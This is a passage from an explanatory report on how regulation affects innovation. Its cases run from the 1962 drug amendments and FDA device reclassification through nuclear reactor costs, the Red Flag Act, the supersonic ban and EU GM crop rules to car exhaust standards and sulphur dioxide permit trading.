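To separate the two, the economists assumed that regulation had caused none of the British decline before 1971, and that American productivity would have fallen at the British rate without the amendments. They estimated that the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 within a decade, accounting for more than a third of the total rise in cost. These assumptions probably make the estimate too low, since Britain had also tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies developed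 many drugs with American buyers in mind. The main weakness of the comparison is that the British figures begin only in 1960. It is still much better evidence than Peltzman's, and the effect it attributes to the law is smaller but still large.

### Were the lost drugs any good?

The FDA at first called the decline an illusion, saying that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Medical experts have never agreed on a list of important drugs, but most of the lists Grabowski and colleagues consulted showed a fall. Sales figures also suggest one. The number of new chemical entities introduced in the United States fell 67 per cent, from 233 in 1957–61 to 76 in 1967–71, and their share of all prescription drug sales fell 72 per cent, from 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent. If companies had given up only on marginal products, the share of sales should have fallen much less than the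 number of drugs. Sales are an imperfect measure of importance, though, because heavy marketing can sell a mediocre drug and a cure for a rare disease may sell very little.

Defenders of the law have a better argument, which is that companies would run too few good trials without an efficacy requirement. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Rethinking Pharmaceutical Innovation Policy* distinguishes between a promising compound and information about whether it is safe and effective, both of which a drug company produces. A patent protects the compound. The information is useful to every doctor, patient and rival company, but the firm that pays for it cannot charge most of them, and it may show that the firm's own product is worthless. Some of the burden attributed to the 1962 law therefore produced valuable information.

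Hooper and Henderson reply that doctors and patients test drugs every day. More than one in five outpatient prescriptions in the United States is for a use that the FDA has not approved, and some of these uses have become standard treatment. Urologists, for instance, began treating bladder cancer with a tuberculosis vaccine before the FDA approved it for that purpose. But these drugs had already passed the FDA's tests for some other condition, so their success is weak evidence about drugs that have passed none. Hooper and Henderson also concede that when a patient recovers, nobody can be sure that the drug was responsible, which is why researchers run controlled trials.

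Peltzman measured the value of information by whether drugs kept their sales, which assumes that doctors eventually find out what works. They probably do for a painkiller, but no single doctor would see enough patients to tell whether a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 5 per cent to 4.

### Later evidence on faster approval

Reforms that speed up approval provide a cleaner test, because they shorten the review but keep the trials. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies and in return required it to meet targets for reviewing applications. Mulligan reports that Tomas Philipson and colleagues found large gains for consumers and in companies' returns on innovation, with minimal loss of safety. This is evidence against slow reviews, but it does not show that the efficacy requirement was a mistake.

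Fees alone do not guarantee faster approval. In 2012 Congress created similar fees for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. The median wait for approval then rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Approvals increased, from 54 a month to 73, only after a new commissioner and a new law in 2017 gave priority to drugs with few or no competing makers. Mulligan estimates that easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, because an inventor's profits end sooner, but that consumers gain more from lower prices than they lose from reduced innovation.

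Mulligan also examined the COVID-19 vaccines. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarising this work, reports that even with an accelerated process, a half-year delay cost the United States about a trillion dollars. This estimate was made in hindsight for vaccines that worked, but a regulator has to decide without knowing which candidates will.

Critics also often cite the growth in development costs. Hooper and Henderson report that the cost of bringing one drug to approval, adjusted for inflation, rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. This is weak evidence about the 1962 law, because a new requirement can explain a jump in costs but not decades of growth at 7.5 per cent a year. That growth needs a cause that also keeps growing, such as increasingly strict demands from the FDA or diseases that are harder to treat.

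### Medical devices: the price of going first

The FDA has had full authority over medical devices since 1976, and its rules depend on a device's risk. Makers of Class I devices, the least risky, generally only have to register their factories. A Class II device usually has to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average reported cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

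The first company to enter a new category of medical device also waits longer for approval than the second. Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014), which studied approvals from 1977 to 2007, found that the first company spent 34 per cent longer under review, a difference of 7.2 months. The published version (2017) estimates that this delay costs at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for early applicants.

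Stern found that the wait had little to do with the difficulty of assessing novel technology. Procedure mattered more. Once the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would be judged, later approvals took about 40 per cent less time. Firms short of money were 25 to 52 per cent less common among pioneers than among followers, which fits the idea that they could not afford to go first.

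Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) rely on this result in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* to argue that uncertainty about rules does more damage than the rules themselves. The result supports the claim that clarity helps, but it doesn't show how much innovation clear rules prevent, because every company in Stern's data had to get approval. Some of the pioneer's wait may also be unavoidable, since officials learn what to ask for by handling the first application, and rivals then benefit from the resulting guidance.

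### Devices moved to lighter rules

Measuring the burden of approval itself requires products that escaped it. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) uses types of medical device that the FDA chose, on its own initiative, to move into a lower class. The agency moved twelve of the device types studied, including everyday soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II, and a larger group of low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Companies found these decisions hard to predict, and the one on contact lenses took nearly ten years.

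Rogers compared each type with several groups of devices that the FDA had not moved at the time: those with similar earlier patenting, those that treat similar conditions, and those that the FDA moved later. Each type and its comparison groups had followed similar trends before the change.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up about 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
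| New firms entering | Up 164–284% in patent data; 600% in FDA applications | Up 72% in patent data |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change; hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

Some of the percentages are large because the starting numbers were small. A 600 per cent rise in new firms means a rise from about one newcomer per device type every ten years to about seven. Fiedler converts the results into absolute numbers in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a discussion of an earlier draft. A move from Class III to Class II was followed by about 15 more patents a year on a base of 8, and 2.3 more new devices on a base of 0.5. The estimated fall in prices is also less certain than it looks. Rogers used a language model to match devices to hospital procedures, and the estimate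 was about 13 per cent when professional medical coders did the matching.

Rogers attributes the surprising improvement in safety to liability. A firm with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing to its FDA clearance. When the device moved to Class I, the firm lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this account. Safety improved more at large firms, which have assets that victims can claim, than at small ones, which can escape large claims through bankruptcy. Safety did not change when the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, after the legal defence had already disappeared. The second finding also makes it less likely that firms simply reported fewer injuries once the FDA was paying less attention.

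The study does not show that approval is useless, because the FDA chose devices it already considered relatively safe, and most had been in use for decades. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II increases harm until the technology is about 30 years old, and that moving one from Class II to Class I does so until about 63 years. These thresholds come from straight lines fitted to scattered data, so they are imprecise. But it makes sense that looser rules are safer for older technologies, since premarket tests are most valuable while nobody knows how a product fails.

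For newer and riskier devices, the evidence favours testing. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the EU, which required less evidence before sale. They found that the stricter American tests gave doctors and patients valuable information. In their model, American requirements were indistinguishable from the level that produces the greatest total benefit, and the EU would have gained from more testing. Their findings and those of Rogers, often quoted on opposite sides, can both be right because they concern devices at different stages of life.

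### Nuclear reactors

An American utility needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and to run it. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared costs in seven countries. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, and plants still under construction during the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island were especially expensive. Most other countries had much milder increases, and South Korea's costs fell. Reactors therefore do not have to become more expensive as countries build more of them. The figures leave out interest, so they understate the cost of long delays.

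Safety rules explain part of the increase in American nuclear construction costs. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only some of that. The effect of safety rules is hard to separate from other soft costs, because when a rule requires inspectors to check every weld, the expense is recorded as labour.

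The rules for American reactors cost more to meet because they could change during construction. Until 1989 utilities got a construction permit first and an operating licence years later, and they often started building before the design was complete. A new requirement could then force a builder to tear out finished work. American utilities also ordered many different designs from different suppliers, so crews learned less from one plant to the next. In France a single state-owned utility built long series of nearly identical reactors, and South Korea also repeated its designs.

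Changing the licensing process has not been enough to solve this. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had a single licence for construction and operation, under a system meant to settle safety questions in advance. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate. Their builders started work before the detailed designs were finished, and the workforce had little experience of nuclear construction because the country had started almost no reactors for decades. Regulation may have contributed to that loss of experience, but so did slower growth in electricity demand and cheap natural gas.

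Recent reforms aim mainly to shorten reviews. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to work more efficiently. A May 2025 executive order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. In December 2025, NRC staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, well ahead of the original schedule. Faster reviews save money before construction starts, but Vogtle's largest overruns came after construction began.

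### Delay or suppression

After 1962 the FDA's average review time grew from about seven months to 27. Fewer new drugs appeared in 1967–71 than in 1962–66, whereas longer reviews alone would have caused a dip of only a couple of years. The missing drugs didn't simply go abroad, since the number of American discoveries reaching the British market also fell sharply during the 1960s. This points to suppression, although a shortage of promising research leads may explain part of the decline.

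Some drugs were merely delayed in America. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that after 1962 a growing share of American discoveries went on sale first, or only, in Britain. Innovation also became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could choose where to launch.

Delay can suppress new products because a patent usually lasts twenty years from filing. If development and approval take twelve of those years, the company has eight left to sell without competition. Two more years of review remove a quarter of that time, so a drug that was barely worth developing is no longer worth the investment. The same problem affects European medical devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the EU market by about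 13 per cent. The EU already allows such an extension for medicines but not for devices.

In Rogers's data, the two effects have different timing. Applications for new devices jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, too quickly for anyone to have invented the products since the change, so these devices had been delayed. Some had been waiting for cheaper approval, and others were probably already on sale in Europe. Patents rose slowly and stayed high for years, whereas a backlog would have run out. Rogers also found no matching fall in patents for similar devices, so inventors had not just switched products. This is good evidence that, for devices moved out of Class III, the old rules had suppressed inventions as well as delaying them.

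Reactors are harder to classify. American rules did not suppress the technology worldwide, because other countries kept building reactors. But within the United States, when a utility cancelled a reactor in 1980, the result was more than a delay. The utility met the demand with other power stations, many of which ran for decades, and the crews who would have learned from building the reactor found other work.

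## Bans and limits on use: early motor vehicles, supersonic flight and GM crops

Drug companies and reactor builders can apply for permission, but some rules forbid a use outright or allow it only on terms that make it pointless. Suppression should be easiest to find under such rules. In each case below, the question is whether the rule suppressed the technology, delayed it or displaced it.

### The Red Flag Act

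Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 covered every vehicle on a public road that moved by steam or by "any other than Animal Power". Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag, warn riders, and help horses get past. The speed limit was 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, with fines of up to £10.

Parliament was worried about traction engines, not cars, which did not exist yet. These steam-powered machines weighed up to 14 tons and hauled loads along roads built for carts. Members described fatal accidents and engines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. One member, Mr Ayrton, objected that slow engines would obstruct traffic more than fast ones, and suggested that ten miles an hour might suit London better than two.

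Marsden (2015), in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, reports that competitors, including railways and operators of horse-drawn carriages, lobbied for the law. Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* says the Acts were originally meant to protect the railways. The debates show that the danger was also real, so safety concerns and competitors' interests probably both contributed to the law.

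The law stopped requiring a flag before the first petrol car was built. According to Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014), an act of 1878 removed the requirement, though somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle, now at a distance of 20 yards. In January 1896 a constable in Kent pursued William Arnold, who was driving an imported Benz at about 8 miles an hour with nobody walking in front. The trip cost Arnold more than £4 in fines and legal costs. Later that year Parliament freed vehicles weighing less than three tons from the old rules and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour, which local government boards could reduce to 12.

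### What the Act cost British car makers

The Act could have held back petrol cars in Britain for about eight years, since Karl Benz built his first in 1885 and one reached Britain in 1888. Critics often say that the Act held British motoring back for three decades and cost the country its early lead, but before 1888 it could only have held back steam vehicles. It may well have done so. In 1875 the French engineer Amédée Bollée drove a steam carriage from Le Mans to Paris at an average speed that would have been illegal in Britain. Whether British engineers would have built something similar without the Act is unknown.

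Imports and domestic manufacture grew quickly once the law changed, which suggests that the old law had delayed the adoption of motor vehicles. Traffic in Towns reports nearly 400,000 vehicles in use by 1914.

Lasting damage to British manufacturers is harder to establish, and some economic historians think the Act hardly mattered. Britain had efficient steam engines and cheap coal, which gave engineers less reason to work on petrol engines. Its large engineering firms mostly stayed out of the car business, and the firms that entered it cared more about craftsmanship than about production methods or the market. Demand was also smaller than in America, although that cannot explain why France did so much better than Britain. Harry Lawson founded the first British manufacturing group in November 1895, a year before the new law took effect, though he may have done so because he expected the law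 to change.

Germany is a useful comparison because it invented the petrol car and had no equivalent national law. In 1913 France made about 45,000 vehicles, Britain 34,000 and Germany around 20,000. If restrictive law had decided which country led, Britain should not have overtaken Germany within seventeen years. The lost years could still partly explain France's lead over Britain. The evidence fits a delay of several years in car use, with some early manufacture moving to the Continent, better than it fits suppression.

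The Act is often cited as a warning against new rules. *AI and Crypto Are Becoming Regulatory Frenemies*, a 2023 Advisor Perspectives column, uses it to argue against regulating either technology and predicts that today's attempts will look equally silly to future generations. But the column also argues that the car transformed society regardless of what regulators wanted. If so, the Act did little lasting harm and is a poor example of regulation stopping a technology.

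### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound (above Mach 1) creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a loud crack called a sonic boom. In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms in about six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorisation.

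The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes replacing the ban, explains why the agency limited speed rather than sonic booms in 1973. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. The FAA said at the time that it did not object to speed itself, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

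Flying a quiet supersonic aircraft would still have broken the rule. The FAA grants authorisations only for listed research and testing purposes, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. A company could prove that its aircraft was quiet, but it could not sell tickets for supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles. By the early 1970s, aerodynamicists had worked out that reshaping an aircraft could soften its boom. But manufacturers had little commercial reason to pursue the idea, and much of the later flight research depended on government money. NASA's experimental X-59, built to test a softened boom, first flew only in October 2025.

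It is much less clear that the ban suppressed a supersonic airline industry. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban. The Anglo-French Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, where the American ban did not apply, but only fourteen entered airline service. The Soviet Tu-144 had an overland route from Moscow to Alma-Ata but made only 55 passenger flights. Both aircraft burned enormous amounts of fuel, and the Tu-144 was also unreliable. Overland routes would have helped Concorde, but the supersonic airliners of the 1970s would probably have struggled even without any ban. The stronger criticism is that the ban suppressed work on the quieter aircraft that might have followed.

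### The proposed noise limit

On 6 June 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the FAA to repeal the ban and adopt a standard based on noise. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reported that the agency's head signed the proposal on 30 June 2026. It would let operators exceed Mach 1 if the pressure of any boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Operators could choose how to meet this limit but would have to satisfy the FAA that their method worked.

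The most likely method at first is Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the descending shock waves back upwards. If the aircraft flies high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the waves turn before they reach the ground, and people below hear at most a low rumble. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025 under a special authorisation.

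The proposal would still ban an aircraft from flying over land if it softens its boom but not enough to get below the limit. The FAA argues that low-boom designs need more research, and it does not expect an international standard for them until 2031. The limit is also based on pressure alone, although people hear a gradual rise in pressure as quieter than a sudden rise of the same size. An aircraft shaped to make the rise gradual could therefore bother people much less than its pressure reading implies and still be illegal over land.

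The public could comment until 17 August 2026. A second rule must set noise limits for take-off and landing before the FAA can certify a supersonic airliner. The FAA aims to finalise both rules by mid-2027. Congress may also act. The House passed its own bill in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved supersonic legislation in July, according to Rep. Troy Nehls's office (*Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee*, 2026).

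None of this measures what the ban cost. The FAA estimates that its proposal would save $2.4 million, but that figure covers only the work of processing special authorisations and excludes the value of any aircraft that companies would have built without the ban.

### GM crops: the same trait under different rules

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another organism. Since 1990 the EU has required approval before anyone releases such a plant, and the law covers plants according to the method used to breed them. Canada instead examines plants with new traits, however they were produced. The United States also looks mainly at the product, although its agriculture department has traditionally asked whether a developer used genetic material from a plant pest.

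European farmers, for example, grow weedkiller-tolerant sunflowers that breeders developed without inserting a gene. These varieties need no GM approval. A sunflower with an inserted gene for the same tolerance would need approval, even though farmers might spray the same chemical on either crop.

The European system formally requires prior approval for GM crops, as for medicines, but for cultivation it has worked more like a ban. Several governments blocked decisions from 1998, and the EU approved no new GM crop of any kind until 2004. European farmers now grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that was approved in 1998 and is grown mostly in Spain. The German chemical company BASF applied in 1996 to sell Amflora, a potato with starch for industrial use. It received approval in 2010, but a court annulled the approval in 2013.

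### Where the research went

Notifications of GM field trials in the EU fell by 76 per cent between 1998 and 2001, while American regulators continued to authorise around a thousand releases a year. In a survey for the European Commission, 39 per cent of the companies and research institutes that replied, and 61 per cent of the companies alone, had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, where the Swiss company Syngenta had already concentrated much of its research.

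This is good evidence of displacement, because activity fell in Europe while it continued in America, and some companies moved from Europe to America. The crops also spread abroad, and GM varieties now account for more than 90% of American maize, soya and cotton.

The law was only part of the reason, though. European consumers distrusted GM food, particularly after the scandal over "mad cow" disease. Supermarkets removed it from their own-brand products, which gave companies less reason to develop GM crops, even ones the law allowed. Activists also destroyed field trials. When BASF left, it blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers and farmers as well as politicians.

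Animal feed helps to separate the effect of public distrust from that of the approval system. European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya, which the EU does approve, and shops don't have to label meat from these animals as GM. Feed buyers were therefore willing to use GM crops, and Spanish farmers who grow the insect-resistant maize sell much of it for feed. Public distrust better explains why European shops don't sell GM tomatoes than why most European farmers don't grow GM feed crops. The approval system probably did more to prevent farmers from growing them.

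BASF also abandoned potatoes intended for European growers instead of moving the research elsewhere. One of them resisted blight, the disease behind the Irish famine. Regulation suppressed those varieties but not the general idea, since an American company later sold its own blight-resistant GM potato.

### The new law on gene editing

Newer techniques can make a single change at a chosen point in a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the GM law, while older methods that use radiation or chemicals, which can cause thousands of random mutations, remained exempt.

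On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a separate law for these plants, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026). The Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026) describes it as a shift in focus from the method to the characteristics of the finished plant. Category 1 contains plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, the law treats the plants much like conventional ones. Other edited plants fall into category 2 and stay under stricter rules. The law applies from 2028, two years after it enters into force.

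Some rules still depend on how a plant was made. *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, notes that organic farmers may not use any edited plants and that member states may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants. Crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law, even if they pose no greater risk than conventional ones.

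### Two tests for a restriction

These cases suggest asking whether a restriction targets a harm or a technology, and whether it ends when someone finds a way to avoid the harm.

| Rule | What it restricted | Main harm feared | When the law made room for a safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive Act 1865 | Any road vehicle without animal power | Accidents and frightened horses | 1896, for vehicles under three tons |
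| US supersonic ban 1973 | Speed above Mach 1 | Sonic booms | Proposed in 2026, for flights with almost no boom at the surface |
| EU GM law 1990 | Plants made by certain methods | Damage to health or the environment | From 2028, for some edited plants |

Regulating a technology by name can be reasonable at first, because a rule that names a harm instead needs a way to measure that harm. A village constable in 1865 could see whether a man was walking in front of an engine, but he could not measure how dangerous the engine was. The FAA in 1973 could not say how much sonic boom was acceptable. With GM crops, some of the worry was about harms that nobody had yet identified, and no legislator can set a numerical limit on those.

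Banning a technology, rather than limiting its harm, becomes a problem when the technology improves and the rule stays the same. An inventor who finds a way to avoid the harm must first persuade a government to change the law, whereas a limit on the harm would let the inventor go ahead at once. Limits on car exhaust rewarded cleaner engines in this way. Established competitors can lobby against lifting a ban, while many of the firms that would benefit do not exist yet.

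A legislature that cannot measure a harm could still make a ban expire on a set date unless it votes to renew it. The FAA's 1973 rule on supersonic flight had no such date. The FAA foresaw supersonic flights without a boom at the surface and created a procedure for testing them, but it never said what test result would be good enough to end the ban.

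## Rules that change the direction of research: car exhausts, sulphur dioxide and the ozone layer

A rule that limits a harm lets a firm keep selling cars, electricity or refrigerators if it finds a cleaner way to make them. Whether anyone looks for one depends largely on who would pay for it. Someone who buys a cleaner car pays for a benefit that everyone else in the city shares. In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that buyers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars and that government therefore had to shape the market, as Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*.

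### Why research can go the wrong way

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Starting in the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, developed this idea into the theory of directed technical change, in which firms choose to improve the technology that promises the most profit. Prices affect that choice, and so does market size, because an improvement earns more when it applies to more sales.

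Suppose a carmaker sells $1 billion of petrol engines a year and $50 million of clean ones, and has one team of engineers. The team could make the petrol engine 1 per cent more valuable to buyers, which is worth $10 million a year, or the clean engine 10 per cent more valuable, which is worth $5 million. The firm will choose the petrol project, although the clean engine has far more room for improvement. If a rule moves $450 million of sales from petrol to clean engines, the petrol project is worth $5.5 million and the clean one $50 million, so the firm will move the team to the clean engine.

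The misdirection can also reinforce itself. Each improvement to the petrol engine increases its sales and gives engineers more to build on, which makes the next improvement more profitable. Acemoglu and his co-authors later showed that, for this reason, an economy with a long history of dirty innovation tends to continue with it. In their model, a temporary policy can be enough to redirect research if the clean technology is a close substitute for the dirty one. Once the clean technology has caught up, firms keep improving it because doing so is profitable.

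Inventors do seem to respond to financial incentives. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, cites estimates that a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices increases patenting of clean car technology by 8 to 10 per cent. A rule that makes pollution expensive should work the same way, although a fuel price is not itself a regulation. The theory also implies a drawback, since engineers who start working on exhausts stop working on something else.

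### Three versions of the Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter proposed in 1991 that strict environmental rules can support innovation, and economists have since split his idea into three claims. The definitions below roughly follow Meyers and de Streel's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

| Version | Claim | Test |
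|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The rule turns research towards the regulated problem | Did that problem's share of research rise? |
| Weak | The rule brings about innovation that would not otherwise have happened | Did more appear than in a comparable field without the rule? |
| Strong | The innovation raises productivity by enough to outweigh the cost of complying | Are firms more productive than they would have been without the rule? |

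In the narrow version, regulation redirects innovation, and in the weak version it has an enabling effect. These labels are not standard. In an influential 1997 paper, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer used "narrow" for the claim that only certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, so two studies that support the "narrow" version may have tested different claims.

The strong version is the most surprising, because a firm should not need a law to make it adopt a cleaner process that saves money. Porter argues that managers overlook savings until something forces them to look, and that firms regulated early gain a head start when other countries adopt similar rules. A rule can fail the strong test and still be worth having, because cleaner air benefits the public even if the firm's shareholders gain nothing.

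### Car exhausts and the Clean Air Act of 1970

A technology-forcing standard sets a limit that no product on the market can meet, and a date for meeting it. California began using such standards for cars in the 1960s, and Congress adopted them in the Clean Air Act of 1970, according to EM's *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (2009). The 1970 law required new cars to emit 90 per cent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. These were performance standards, set in grams per mile.

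The device that eventually did so was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system whose coating, usually of platinum or similar metals, turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that as early as 1957 the car industry's own researchers judged it the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, but warned readers not to expect it on cars soon.

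California then tried to speed things up with a 1963 law that required exhaust controls on new cars within a year of the state certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters made by chemical and parts companies. In August the carmakers announced that they could supply their own devices for the 1966 models after all. None of these used a catalyst. Most of the changes were to the carburettor and spark timing, and some companies added an air pump.

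The industry's objections to the 1970 law were much louder. Lee Iacocca of Ford said it "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*). The law allowed the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year if companies could not meet them despite good-faith efforts. Five companies had applied for a suspension by April 1972. At the hearings, the chemical company Engelhard said it had tested a converter that met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, half the required distance. Ford, which was developing the converter with Engelhard, replied that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975.

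The EPA refused the suspension, the carmakers sued, and a federal appeals court sent the decision back. In April 1973 the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, granted the extra year but set interim limits. Outside California a 1975 car could emit 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, compared with 0.41 under the original limit. Time reported that the compromise angered everybody, with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader calling it "capitulation" and the chairman of General Motors saying he was "dismayed". Ruckelshaus expected only a tenth of the cars sold outside California to need converters in 1975, but most new cars sold in the country that year had one.

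In 1977 Congress again postponed the full limits, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. Early converters treated only hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. By 1977 there was also a three-way converter, which removes nitrogen oxides as well, provided that an oxygen sensor and a control system keep the engine burning about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president had called it "a theoretical possibility". Volvo, the first company to ask for a suspension in 1972, put it on cars sold in California in late 1976, and General Motors planned to fit it to every car from the 1981 model year. The EPA estimated the cost of the 90 per cent reduction at about $746 a car.

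The converter depended on a second rule. Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, and carmakers could not make oil companies remove it. From 1974 the EPA required drivers to use unleaded petrol in new cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes. Without that requirement, even a determined carmaker would have struggled to sell a car with a converter.

### What the patents show

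Lee and colleagues searched American patent records from 1970 to 1998 and found 2,098 company patents on controlling car emissions. The number rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. It rose again around the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which tightened the limits. The researchers measured the strictness of the rules by the cost of the emission controls on each car. Stricter rules were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, and both carmakers and their suppliers responded. In 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the limits, stricter rules were weakly associated with fewer patents.

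A general boom in car research cannot easily explain this pattern, because the analysis controls for the total number of car patents. But the study has no comparison group of carmakers that escaped the rules, and Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether the extra work came at the expense of other research, so the patents support the narrow version better than the weak one. The converter's history is better evidence for the weak version. Chemical companies had offered working converters in 1964, but carmakers mass-produced none before the 1970 law. The law brought this existing invention into commercial use.

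The fall in patents after the mid-1970s also shows a weakness of fixed limits. A carmaker that meets a limit of 0.41 grams per mile earns nothing extra by cutting emissions to 0.3.

### Sulphur dioxide: the same machine under two rules

The same weakness was more obvious in power stations. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. A power station can reduce these emissions by burning low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the smoke. In 1977 Congress required most new coal-burning plants to use scrubbers, generally ones that removed 90 per cent of the gas. This was close to a design standard, and Congress chose it partly to protect the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal.

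The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 replaced this requirement with a trading system. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. The government fixed the total number of permits, and plants could buy and sell them. This is still regulation, since a plant without enough permits breaks the law, but it changes what an inventor can earn. Suppose a plant produces 100,000 tons of the gas a year before cleaning. A scrubber that removes 95 per cent instead of 90 removes another 5,000 tons, which was worth nothing to the plant under the old rule but is worth $500,000 a year with permits at $100 a ton.

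Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used this change to compare the two kinds of rule. He found that patents on sulphur dioxide controls peaked before trading began and did not recover after 1990. This decline does not count against trading if plants already had a cheaper way to cut emissions. One reason for it is that plants no longer needed scrubbers. Deregulation of the railways had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to transport, and fuel switching accounted for about 55 per cent of the reduction in emissions in 1995. Permits also sold for around $100 a ton at times, when forecasters had expected at least $250.

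Popp then asked what the patents had achieved. He matched them to 180 scrubbers at American power plants and estimated how much useful knowledge existed when each one started work. A patent granted *s* years earlier counts towards this stock of knowledge with the weight

e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s*+1))).

The first part accounts for old knowledge becoming obsolete, and the second for the time new knowledge takes to spread. A patent counts for 22 per cent of its full value in its first year, 48 per cent after four years and 13 per cent after twenty.

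| | Under the 1977 scrubber rule | In the 1990s, under the trading law |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of new patents on operating costs | Lower | Lower |
| Effect of one patent on the share of gas removed, after four years | +0.0003% (1970s and 1980s patents) | +0.024% |
| Typical scrubber installed | 44% removed exactly 90% of the gas | 73% removed at least 95% |

Under the old rule, every new plant had to buy a scrubber, so inventors could profit by making scrubbers cheaper to run but not by making them remove more sulphur dioxide. Trading let them profit from either. Popp tested whether the older patents contained better designs that nobody had yet had a reason to install. He changed the weights so that patents from the late 1970s would have their greatest effect in the mid-1990s, and they still made almost no difference to removal.

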